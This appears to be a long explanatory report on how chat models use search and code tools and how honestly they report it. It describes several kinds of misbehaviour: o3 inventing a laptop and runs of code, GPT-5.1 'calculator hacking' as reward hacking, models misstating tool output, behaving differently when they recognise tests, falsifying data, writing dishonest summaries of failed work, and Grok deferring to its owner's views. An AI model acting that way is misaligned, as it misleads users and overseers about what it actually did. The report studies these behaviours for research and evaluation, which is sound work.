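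The same tools often helped a great deal on hard problems. Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 11.9% to 62.9%. Part of that gain is probably due to chance, because a problem that a model happened to fail in most of its eight attempts will tend to go better the next time anyway, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gain of 51 points. Removing the tools would therefore be a poor solution. These models lack a good way to tell easy problems from hard ones. Across all the models Zeng and colleagues tested, the number of tool calls per problem was only slightly higher on hard problems than on easy ones.

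Models also called tools that could not help. When Zeng and colleagues offered only tools unrelated to the question, the leading models called none of them 80.2% of the time on average, and the open models 62.5%.

### Why models overuse tools

Zeng and colleagues found that one of two causes is that models misjudge what they can answer from memory. They collected 1,024 answers to each problem without tools, then compared the share that were correct with how often the model called a tool. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls per problem even on problems where more than 90% of its unaided answers were right. On problems where fewer than 20% were right, Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 often made no calls. When the researchers trained a larger model to prefer correct answers with few calls, its tool use fell by 82.8% and its accuracy rose by 3%.

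The other cause is a training reward that depends only on the final answer. Zeng and colleagues found that the number of calls grew by 65% during such training. When the reward also favored fewer calls, two models made 66.7% and 60.7% fewer without losing accuracy. The mathematics model ReTool, whose reward ignored the number of calls, also overuses its tool. Its larger version averaged about three calls on each easy problem and scored 6.3 points lower on those problems with the tool than without it.

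Telling a model to use tools less is a cruder fix. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a test with problems that range from trivial to practically impossible without a tool. The six open models had tools available throughout and used them freely. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy problems, such as naming the capital of France.

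Adding "only if necessary" to the prompt changed almost nothing. Telling the models that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced the number of calls, including calls the models needed. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model lost about 17 percentage points of accuracy on easy problems and 42 on hard ones for each call per problem that this instruction saved. The largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, lost almost no accuracy, so the loss may be smaller in the even larger models used in chat products.

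Sun and colleagues also had the models first reason about whether they needed a tool. This prevented some needless calls but made both Llama models much less accurate. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it wrote that it would call a tool but then produced no valid call.

### A better signal inside the model

A language model turns a question into long lists of numbers, called hidden states, and generates its answer from them. Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a simple separate program, to predict whether a model would fail a problem without its tool. The probe used only the hidden states from just before the model began to answer.

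The probe's AUROC score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen problem that needs a tool above a randomly chosen one that doesn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across the six models, the probe scored between 0.89 and 0.96, much better than the models' own written reasoning about whether they needed a tool. Even the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B, whose tool use collapsed when it had to reason first, clearly showed when it needed one.

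Cheng and colleagues then asked why this signal doesn't lead to the right action. They trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and the two directions would roughly line up if the model's calls followed its need. They partly did at some earlier points in the computation, but they were almost at right angles at the final point, from which the model produces its next piece of text. A change toward "needs a tool" at that point therefore has little effect on "will call a tool". In most of the wrong choices they traced, the need probe's prediction was correct.

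They also used the need probe to decide whether the model should call a tool. When the probe indicated that a tool was needed, software forced the model to begin a tool call. Otherwise, the software blocked the call. On new arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong choices fell from 41.6% to 9.4%. On new factual questions, it fell less, from 30.5% to 19.9%.

A probe can succeed by picking up on how a question looks, so its success doesn't establish the conclusion suggested by both papers' titles, that models "know" when they need a tool and fail to act on it. A multiplication of two enormous numbers is obviously hard, and many of the hardest factual questions in When2Tool concern invented people and events. Cheng and colleagues acknowledged that difficulty is visible on the surface in arithmetic but not in factual questions, and their probes were weaker on factual questions. Sun and colleagues'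 probe still scored at least 0.83 when they tested it on problems of a single difficulty level, so appearance probably doesn't explain everything.

A good estimate of whether a model needs help doesn't guarantee a better answer either. Wu and colleagues built a similar probe and used it to control when models called a tool. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the entity task rose from 0.72 to 0.76, mainly because the model searched more. But on GSM-Hard, the probe made Mistral call the calculator for 43% of the problems instead of 5%, and accuracy fell from 51% to 43%. Mistral may have needed help with those problems, as the probe indicated, but the calculator didn't provide it. Attempts to predict from hidden states how much a tool would help gave only small and unreliable gains.

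### The same question, minutes apart

Most of these tests used questions chosen to be difficult or obscure. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, looked at more ordinary ones. In September 2025 they sent several systems 4,706 queries, most of them based on what people had typed into search engines and ChatGPT. One system was GPT-4o with a search tool it could use or ignore. On most sets of queries, its typical answer cited no web pages. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's search results, typically cited nine.

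Not searching was sensible for some questions. When Kirsten and colleagues asked for the capitals of 249 countries and territories, GPT-4o never searched, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, for which search was also optional, searched every time. Neither made any mistakes. The only error came from AI Overviews, which gave the capital of Georgia as Atlanta, confusing the country with the American state.

GPT-4o searched more for topics that were in the news, typically citing at least five pages, but it didn't always search when asked about events only a day or so old. When asked for the cause of death of the boxer Ricky Hatton, one of the most popular searches that day, it said he was alive. Over all the trending queries, its answers covered 51% of the main points the researchers identified, compared with 72% for a version of GPT-4o that always searched.

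Kirsten and colleagues also asked questions with a yes, no or mixed answer and repeated them five minutes later. With its normal settings, GPT-4o with optional search changed its answer to 18% of the questions. With its randomness set as low as possible, it still changed its answer to 9%. AI Overviews first correctly answered that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, but five minutes later answered that it does.

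Even Perplexity's Sonar, which always searches, changed its answer on 27% of the questions within five minutes. Some of these apparent changes may be errors by the model that sorted the answers into yes, no and mixed, but the Soria example is a clear reversal. Because answers can change this quickly, one correct answer, like the one the Tow Center received on 5 January, doesn't show that the next user will get it too.

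### What a skipped search costs

In August 2025, OpenAI measured how much more often GPT-5's reasoning model made mistakes when it couldn't browse the web. The model wrote long answers about concepts and about particular people, places and things, as well as biographies of notable people. An older model, o3, listed the claims in each answer and checked them online. The table shows the share of claims OpenAI found to be wrong with and without browsing.

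| Questions about | GPT-5, no browsing | GPT-5, browsing | o3, no browsing | o3, browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| People, places and things | 1.4% | 0.8% | 7.9% | 5.1% |
| Biographies | 3.7% | 1.0% | 24.2% | 5.7% |

The number of extra mistakes the models made without searching depended heavily on the subject. In a biography with 30 claims, GPT-5 would make about one mistake from memory and 0.3 with browsing. o3 would make about seven and two. In an explanation of a concept, GPT-5 would make 0.3 mistakes from memory and 0.2 with browsing, a difference few readers would notice.

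Exact references were affected more. Without internet access, GPT-5 got 39% of citations wrong, according to a researcher quoted in a Nature report that appears in Human Progress' *OpenAI’s GPT-5 hallucinates less than previous models do*. That was still half the rate of the older GPT-4o.

These are 2025 models. Wu and colleagues' entity task provides a newer comparison, for GPT-5.5, in which forced search raised the share of correct claims only from 85% to 86%. Searches improved some answers and made others worse, and the two effects nearly canceled out. Users still got a worse answer when the model skipped a search for one of the names where searching helped. For an event after the knowledge cutoff, such as Maduro's capture, the model has no right answer in memory, and none of OpenAI's three sets of questions was designed to test that case.

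Even with a search engine available, models make more errors than the table suggests. OpenAI also tested its models on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing enabled. GPT-5's reasoning model got 4.5% of its claims wrong, several times its rate on the test questions, and 4.8% of its answers contained at least one major error. The fast model, which answered most questions in ChatGPT at the time, made at least one major error in 11.6% of its answers. The grading was rough, since people agreed with the grading model on only 75% of claims. OpenAI did not report how many of the faulty answers came from a search that went wrong and how many came from the model not searching.

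## Can users believe a model that says it searched or ran code?

A chat model that skips a search can still write "I checked the latest figures". This is a false report of tool use, meaning that the model says it searched, ran or checked something when it did not. It is worse for the user than a skipped search alone because it gives them a reason not to check the answer.

A model's statement that it searched or ran code is generated text, separate from the tool record, and isn't guaranteed to match it. It usually does, because the model has just read the tool's result. But models train on text in which people often say they checked something, so a model can be likely to generate that phrase even when no tool has run.

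For the question about 15% of France's population, the words and the record could differ in several ways:

| What happened | What the model writes | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| No tool ran | "I ran this in Python: 10.35 million" | There was no program |
| A search returned 68 million | "The latest source gives 69 million" | The source gives another figure |
| The search tool was unavailable | "About 10.35 million" | The user may assume that a search took place |
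| The browser tool did a multiplication | An answer worded like the result of research | The model read no web page |

All four kinds of mismatch have turned up in real models.

### The laptop that did not exist

In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. OpenAI had given the lab early access to a version of o3 without a code interpreter, so the researchers knew that any claim by the model to have run code was false, even without a tool record. They collected over 1,000 conversations, in which the user's messages came from either a person or a second AI model that the researchers had set up to draw out such claims.

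In 71 of 1,000 transcripts, o3 claimed to have run code outside ChatGPT. Once, it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro and then copied the numbers into its answer. Many of the conversations were attempts to provoke false claims, so this rate does not estimate how often ordinary users would have seen them. The released o3 also had a code interpreter in ChatGPT, so it had less occasion to invent one.

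The way o3 defended these claims matters more to users than the number. In Transluce's main example, a user asked for a large prime number, and o3 supplied one that it claimed to have tested with a Python program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, o3 blamed a mistake in copying it from another window. When the user asked for the real prime, o3 said it was lost because the Python session had closed. The replies were consistent with each other, but the events they described never happened. Asking a model whether it really ran the code is therefore a poor check, because an admission that it didn't would also be generated text and would prove no more than a denial.

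Transluce suggested several causes but did not test them. Some, such as the tendency to invent facts and to agree with the user, apply to every chat model, so they could not explain why OpenAI's reasoning models, including the older o1 and o3-mini, falsely claimed more often than its other models that they had used a code tool. The researchers suggested two further possible causes for that difference.

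One possible cause of false claims about running code is a reward like Search-R1's, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A model that admits it can't compute something gets 0, the same as for a wrong guess, while a lucky guess gets 1. Guessing is never worse under this rule, so training never teaches the model to admit that it lacks a tool. Working through an imaginary program may also help on some problems, because it makes the model go step by step. The habit could carry over to conversations in which the user believes the program really ran.

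The other idea is that o3 lost access to its reasoning between replies. OpenAI's reasoning models generated a chain of thought before each reply, and the software removed it before the next one. When the user asked how o3 had found its prime, the model could read its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it. It had to produce an explanation that fit the answer, and running a Python program is a plausible way to find a prime. This would explain why o3 kept adding details when challenged, but not why it first claimed to have tested the number.

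### Improvising a role or earning a reward

People usually call a false statement a lie only if the speaker knows it is false and hopes to be believed. Some of o3's claims don't fit this description. It told one user that it had spent a weekend reading documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. Users are unlikely to believe this, and they would have no reason to be pleased if they did, since most people prefer a faster answer.

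However, a person who had read the same documents might well have said it. A chat model writes a transcript in which a character called the assistant replies to a user. Its developers train it to make this character helpful, but they can't specify everything about the character, and the model learned to write mostly from text by and about people. Where training hasn't covered a point, the model may write what a human expert would say. On this reading, o3 made up the MacBook as a detail in the character's dialogue, with no regard for the truth, more than as an attempt to deceive its users.

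A competing explanation is that training rewarded such claims. Developers often have another model score answers against a list of what a good answer should contain. That model may score an answer containing "I ran the code and confirmed the result" without checking whether any code ran. If it scores this answer higher than one that presents the result as an estimate, training will make claims of having checked things more common. A model that has learned to exaggerate its effort might also do so when it gains nothing, for example by claiming to have worked all weekend.

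The right fix depends on which reading is correct. If the model is improvising, developers can tell it more about what it is and which tools it has. If it is following a reward, they have to find and correct the scoring that rewards false claims, or the model will keep learning to make them. The MacBook claim fits both readings, since a human programmer would have a laptop and saying it used one makes the answer look tested. A later case is easier to match to one reading.

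### The browser as a calculator

A new kind of false report appeared with GPT-5.1, which became available in ChatGPT in November 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) calls it "calculator hacking". The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched. In the France example, it might take 69 million from memory, use the browser tool to multiply it by 0.15, and present the answer as the result of research.

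This is harder to catch than an invented laptop because there was a real tool call. A record that the model had used its browser would be accurate, but a user who took it as evidence of a search would be wrong. The multiplication would also be correct, but the population, the part of the answer that needed a source, would still come from memory.

This looks more like the behavior of an employee whose manager counts how often they open the browser than an imitation of a human expert. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, classify it as reward hacking, which means earning a reward in training without doing what the reward was for, but they do not describe the reward. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) calls the behavior "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests a possible explanation. Suppose that training rewarded using the browser and penalized bad citations.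 A model could then earn the reward by doing a sum instead of opening web pages, and it would avoid the risk of a penalty because it would have no page to cite.

OpenAI released GPT-5.1 before it had a test for this behavior. Developers can easily miss a fault that they have not thought of, because most safety tests look for known ones. Williams and colleagues therefore developed a method that starts from real conversations:

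1. They take past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. Another model reads the reply and the chain of thought behind it, looks for unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, and counts the familiar ones.
4. After the new model's release, they repeat the count on real conversations and compare it with the forecast.

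When they applied this retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the third step revealed calculator hacking. They consider the result encouraging but limited, because it is a single success with a fairly common behavior.

The method did much worse at predicting how common the behavior would be in GPT-5.4, released in March 2026. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues mainly blame differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently, and have since fixed the difference they believe mattered most.

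### How common false reports are in ordinary chats

In the same research, Williams and colleagues measured the rates of several other kinds of false report in real ChatGPT conversations. The table shows cases per 100,000 replies. The researchers finalized the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release but before they looked at the actual rates.

| What the model did | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
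|---|---|---|---|
| Misstated a tool's output or invented a tool-backed result | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Used the browser as a calculator as if it had searched | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Claimed to have finished a task or answered a question when it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claimed to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Claimed physical experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

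The first row, which OpenAI calls "Lying About Tools", is the most relevant to whether users can believe what a model says about its tools. About one in 480 replies from GPT-5.4 fell into this category. Someone who sent it 20 messages a day would receive about 15 such replies a year, compared with about five from GPT-5.2.

Most statements about tools are therefore probably true, but the share that are false is higher than the rate across all 100,000 replies, which include poems, advice and small talk that involve no tools. If, for illustration, a quarter of all replies mentioned a tool's result, about one in 120 of those would be false. The count also excluded every conversation with an attached file, so it doesn't cover users who upload a spreadsheet and ask for an analysis, for whom an invented calculation could be expensive.

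The rate of misreported tool use more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. Changes in what people asked can't easily explain this, because the forecast of 198.2 came from having GPT-5.4 continue conversations that people had held with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 may have used tools more, which would have given it more results to misreport. The rise in calculator hacking is less certain, since the GPT-5.2 figure is based on at most about two dozen cases.

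Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI checked for deception, the broader category that includes both behaviors. It concluded that the release was unlikely to bring "very significant increases" in misbehavior, especially of the most worrying kinds. Those checks used an earlier version of the simulation. The later version predicted the rise in misreported tools almost exactly, so a developer can now predict at least some such increases.

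The table is also relevant to the dispute about o3. A claim to own a MacBook belongs in the last row, with other invented possessions and experiences. These became less common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while false statements about tools became more common. If improvising a human role caused both, they should tend to rise and fall together. It seems more likely that their causes are at least partly separate, and that training a model not to claim human possessions or experiences doesn't teach it to report its searches accurately.

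All these figures depend on a grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, which can mislabel a reply. "Lying" is a strong word for the first row, because misstating a tool's output includes misreading a number in a search result as well as inventing one, though both give the user a wrong account of the source. The figures cover only the slower reasoning models and users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models.

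### Tests that take the tool away

Newer evidence comes from tests in which a false report is especially likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes one in which the model gets a task that would normally require a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge that the tool was unavailable.

A second test uses programming tasks that OpenAI selected because they tend to produce dishonest answers. The model fails if its final message misleads the user, for example by falsely claiming that it took an action, had access to a tool or verified the result.

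OpenAI compared its GPT-6 models with their GPT-5.6 predecessors, all at the highest reasoning effort. Astra is the most capable GPT-6 model, and Sol and Luna are less capable. The table shows each older model's failure rate divided by that of its successor.

| Older model and newer model | Missing search tool | Programming tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol | Nearly 16 | Nearly 8 |
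| GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna | Nearly 3 | More than 3 |

The Sol and Luna comparisons come from slightly revised versions of the tests, so the table does not establish that GPT-6 Sol is more honest than Astra.

These are large improvements, but a ratio doesn't tell users how often to expect a false report. A tenfold reduction could take the failure rate from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%. The risk in everyday use also depends on how often the tool is missing:

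chance of an unadmitted failure = (chance that the tool is unavailable) × (chance that the model doesn't admit it)

Suppose search is down for 1% of the questions that need it, and the model fails to mention this half the time. One in 200 of these answers would then be given without a search and without any warning. If the model failed to mention the outage only 5% of the time, the figure would be one in 2,000. A more reliable search engine would also lower the figure, even if the model were no more honest.

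OpenAI ran both tests without an instruction it normally includes in its products to prevent this kind of deception, so ChatGPT users should see fewer false reports than the tests produced. Outside developers who build apps on the same model may not include an equivalent instruction.

### Does the model know that it is a test?

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it does with real users, and tests like these are easy to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Their collection did not include the missing-search test, but a question that obviously needs a search may look just as artificial when the model has no search tool.

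Remarks about possibly being in a test also appear more often in Astra's chain of thought than in its predecessor's. In a simulation based on OpenAI employees' programming work, they appeared in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside lab that tested a nearly finished version of Astra for deception, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

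One of Apollo's results resembles the o3 findings. In a simulated research task, Astra, the newer model, falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, far less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which did so in 36 of 100. But when the researchers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction, so questioning it was still not a dependable way to expose them.

There is some evidence that the improvement isn't limited to cases where the model suspects a test. OpenAI reports that in the simulation, which used 54,218 real tasks from employees' work, Astra received fewer flags for deception than GPT-5.6 Sol and 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior of all kinds. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, the reduction was about 57%. This supports the result of the missing-search test only indirectly, because most of the serious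 cases OpenAI describes involve unauthorized actions rather than false reports, and a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

### Honest summaries of failed work

Anthropic has measured a related fault in its Claude models. It gives the model the record of a programming session in which tests fail and some features remain unbuilt, and asks it to summarize the session for the user. An honest summary would mention the failures. Unlike o3, which may have had no access to its earlier reasoning when users questioned it, Claude has the evidence of failure in the text it was given.

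Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, while Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, did so 4.6% of the time. These figures come from Digital Applied (2026), a website that reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model than Fable 5, already had a rate of 3.7%. Sonnet models are also smaller and cheaper than Opus or Fable models, so the fall from 65.2% to 4.6% compares different classes of model as well as different dates. Sonnet 5 would be a fairer comparison with Sonnet 4.6. In its assessment of Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model invents facts and flatters users markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 did, but that its overall behavior falls short of the recent Opus and Mythos models. People who use a cheaper model may therefore get less reliable reports of what it did.

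Comparing Anthropic's percentages with OpenAI's ratios can't show which company's models are more honest, because the tasks and the standards for a dishonest answer differ. A model might summarize failed tests accurately but not mention that it had no search engine.

### Why the remaining cases are hard to count

Between 2025 and 2026, both companies' models became much less likely to make false reports in tests that provoke them, but their record in ordinary conversations is less reassuring. False statements about tools had become more common in GPT-5.4, the last model Williams and colleagues counted, and GPT-5.6 Sol still did badly enough that Astra improved on it tenfold.

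False reports may also be harder to count in newer models. The grading model in those counts read the chain of thought, where a model might write that it has no source before it presents a claim as researched. OpenAI says Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain such remarks than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A lower measured rate for a model like this could therefore come from more honest answers or from less revealing reasoning. The missing-search test avoids this problem because the testers know there was no tool and only have to read the final message.

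Outside researchers can see neither OpenAI's private conversations nor the full chain of thought. Williams and colleagues tested how well they could estimate fault rates without them, using WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. They had the newer models write fresh replies to 100,000 of these conversations. For deception and similar faults, the estimates differed from the real rates by an average factor of 2.5 when the grading model could read the chain of thought, and 3.1 when it could not. The increase in false statements about tools from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 was about as large as this error, so an outside estimate could easily have missed it.

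## What do users see of a tool call, and what stays hidden?

A model's account of its tool use can be false, so a user who wants to check an answer needs the record of its tool calls. Chat products show parts of this record: a notice that the model is searching, the queries it sent, a list of pages, and sometimes its reasoning. Each company decides which parts its users see, and developers who use the same models through an API often see more.

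### What the products show

After a search, ChatGPT mainly shows users links. Answers may include citations that open the cited page, and a Sources button, when available, lists those pages along with other relevant links. OpenAI's help page doesn't describe a way to view the search queries, although ChatGPT has displayed them in the past. In voice conversations, the model says short phrases to signal that it is searching. GPT-6 Pro, which can divide a task among several agents, lets users open each finished part to see what the agent did.

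Grok, the chat model from Elon Musk's company xAI, showed more than this in July 2025. It displayed the exact text of each query, the pages and posts it found, and short notes on its reasoning between searches. When Willison tested Google's Gemini app in April 2025, it showed him no searches.

Companies now show users more of a model's reasoning, partly because of competition. In February 2025, OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users more of the steps its o3-mini model took, under pressure from rivals such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process* (2025). TestingCatalog reported that users noticed the fuller version still read like a summary, and OpenAI acknowledged this.

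Developers get a more systematic record, because OpenAI's API returns an entry for each search action, separate from the answer text. The table compares this record with what OpenAI's help page describes for ChatGPT users.

| | ChatGPT user | Developer using the API |
|---|---|---|
| Sign that a search ran | Citations or a Sources button, in many cases | An entry for every search |
| Queries | No display described | Usually included |
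| Pages the model opened | Not listed separately | An entry for each, with reasoning models |
| Pages found but not cited | Some, under "other relevant links" | The complete list, on request |

The complete list of sources is often longer than the list of citations, which covers only the most relevant pages. The complete list also labels data from live sports, weather and finance feeds. OpenAI requires developers who display search results to show the citations as prominent, clickable links. This rule doesn't cover search queries, so an app can receive the query behind an answer without showing it to the user.

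Even developers can't see Claude's original reasoning. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide to the company's API, explains that a different model summarizes the reasoning and that no setting returns the raw text. On recent models, developers get the summary only if they ask for it. On several models, attempts to make Claude repeat its internal reasoning in the answer may end in a refusal.

### When there is no notice

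If an answer about the population of France has no citations and no Sources button, the model probably answered from memory. How likely that is depends on how reliably the product shows when the model has searched. Suppose the model searches for 500 out of 1,000 such questions, and the product shows 98% of those searches. The 500 answers from memory and 10 of the searched answers are then unmarked, so about 2% of the 510 unmarked answers involved a search. If the product showed only 70% of searches, 150 of 650 unmarked answers, or 23%, would have involved one.

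OpenAI doesn't promise that every search will leave a visible sign. Its help page says that answers using search "may include citations". A Sources button can appear after a search, but according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can also appear because ChatGPT drew on an old conversation, a file or a connected email account. The user has to open it to find out which. GPT-6 can begin answering while its tools are still running, so someone who checks the first few lines for citations may be looking too soon.

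The larger problem is that users have to notice when a tool call is missing. Willison noticed Gemini's missing searches because he was comparing it with ChatGPT and already knew the title of his latest blog post. Someone asking about an unfamiliar subject has neither advantage.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinion

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users had noticed that when they asked for its opinion on a contested subject, it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinion first.

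MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) credited the data scientist Jeremy Howard with documenting this first. Willison heard about it from Howard but, in *Grok* (2025), traced it back through other X users to micah_erfan. Howard reported that 54 of the 64 citations Grok gave for a question about Israel and Palestine concerned Musk's views.

Willison bought a subscription and reproduced the behavior on his first attempt. He asked Grok whom it supported in the conflict and told it to answer in one word. The display showed these steps:

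1. Grok noted that it had no personal opinions and that a search might help with a controversial question.
2. It searched the web for "Elon Musk stance on Israel Palestine conflict".
3. It searched X for Musk's own posts containing the words Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas.
4. It noted that it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer".
5. It answered "Israel".

The two searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, which anyone could inspect through a link that Willison shared.

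Nobody published a rate for how often Grok looked up Musk's views. Willison knew of three runs in which it did, including his own. In a fourth, it searched for its own earlier statements on the conflict and answered "Palestine". Three out of four is not a reliable estimate, because people are more likely to post surprising results than dull ones. The news site TechCrunch found the same behavior on other subjects, including immigration, but a question about the best type of mango produced no search for Musk, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

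The wording of the question also mattered. When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran five searches and produced a long answer with a table of arguments for each side, though he had asked for a single word.

Willison guessed that Grok had inferred from xAI having built it, and Musk owning xAI, that it should use Musk's opinion as a guide to its own. He doubted that xAI had told Grok to follow Musk. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which didn't mention Musk's opinions and included an instruction to find sources representing all sides of a controversy.

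xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI described a related fault as well. Grok has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web, where it found a viral joke in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

As a first response, the company had added a note to the system prompt by 13 July. The note said that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model itself was on its way. Two days later the company added and published an instruction that answers must come from Grok's "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Such an instruction can reduce a behavior without removing the tendency that training produced, which may be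 why xAI had also promised to change the model.

### Why the display made the difference

Users could not tell from Grok's one-word answer that it had searched for Musk's opinion, because many people would give the same answer for their own reasons. Without the displayed query, an outsider would have had to ask Grok hundreds of contested questions and compare its answers with Musk's posts. Even a close match would have been weak evidence of a search, because a model can pick up opinions from its training data. With the query displayed, one run was enough to see the search. Willison (2025) told the Associated Press that users could "watch it literally do a search on X" for Musk's opinion.

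The display mixed generated text with the tool record. The note that Musk's stance "could provide context" was only generated text. The query came from the tool record and was specific enough to reveal the problem without the note. A full list of sources would also have raised suspicion, as Howard's count shows. Citations alone might not have, since a one-word answer leaves little room for them.

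The display showed that Grok had read Musk's posts, but not that they changed its answer. To find out whether they did, someone would have to run the same question many times with and without those posts among the results.

### What ChatGPT adds to a search

A hidden query can also contain information that the user never typed. When ChatGPT rewrites a question for an outside search provider, it may add the user's approximate location or details from saved memories. OpenAI gives two examples that involve restaurants:

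| What the user asks | What ChatGPT also has | Query it may send |
|---|---|---|
| "What are some good restaurants near me?" | An approximate location, San Francisco, from the user's IP address | "top restaurants San Francisco" |
| For nearby restaurants they might like | Saved memories that the user is vegan and lives in San Francisco | "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" |

OpenAI says it doesn't give search providers a user's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) or any account information, but it may share the general location derived from the IP address. Users can also choose to share their device's precise location, but this sharing is off by default.

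These additions usually help. A vegan who asks for restaurants, for example, doesn't have to mention their diet again. But the same process could put something more sensitive into a query. Suppose a user once told ChatGPT about a medical condition and now asks for breakfast ideas. A query that names the condition would probably find better recipes, but it would also reveal the condition to another company. OpenAI wouldn't give that company the user's name, but the user might not expect the condition to leave ChatGPT.

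Rewriting the query also makes answers harder to check. Two people can type the same question and trigger different searches, and neither can repeat the other's without seeing the rewritten query. An outdated saved memory can also put an error in the query. A user who has moved from San Francisco to Chicago could get accurate, well-cited recommendations for the wrong city. That mistake is easy to spot, but one based on an old job or a former diet may not be.

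ChatGPT's Sources list can show which memories, past chats or files contributed to a personalized answer, though OpenAI warns that it may not include every factor. OpenAI omits these personal sources when a user shares the conversation through a link. This protects the user's privacy, but the recipient can't tell that the answer was tailored to someone else.

### When a different model answers

Sometimes users can't see which model wrote the answer. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request for signs of misuse. If they flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic promised to tell users each time the older model answered, and reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

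In the chat app, the switch is easy to see. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the app shows a notice that the model has changed, labels the answer with the model that wrote it, and keeps the model menu on Opus for the rest of the conversation. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same notice and label for two later models.

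Claude's tool use can also trigger a switch to a less capable model, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including memories, files and web search results. For example, a user might ask an innocent question about an outbreak in the news, and Claude might search the web and find a technical page on the virus. If the classifiers flagged that page, the switch would happen because of text the user neither typed nor chose. The user would see a notice of the switch but might not guess its cause.

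The record was harder to use in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code logged the switch as a separate event and not in the text of the answer. Evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had done each task. Anthropic's help page says that Claude Code users get the same notice as everyone else. Both accounts can be true, since a person watching the screen would see a notice that an evaluator collecting hundreds of answers by program would miss.

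In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the safeguards interfered with about 35% of the tasks. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The two groups contained different tasks, so the switch to Opus 4.8 may not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who read only the answers would have attributed both results to Fable 5.

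Anthropic also deliberately hid one safeguard from users. Fable 5 would still answer requests about developing the most advanced language models, but with interventions that made it less effective. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the 319-page system card described these interventions as "not visible to the user". Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

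AI researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy appalling, and other critics said that a tool should either do what a user asks or openly refuse. Anthropic apologized and promised to visibly switch these requests to Opus 4.8, as in the other restricted areas.

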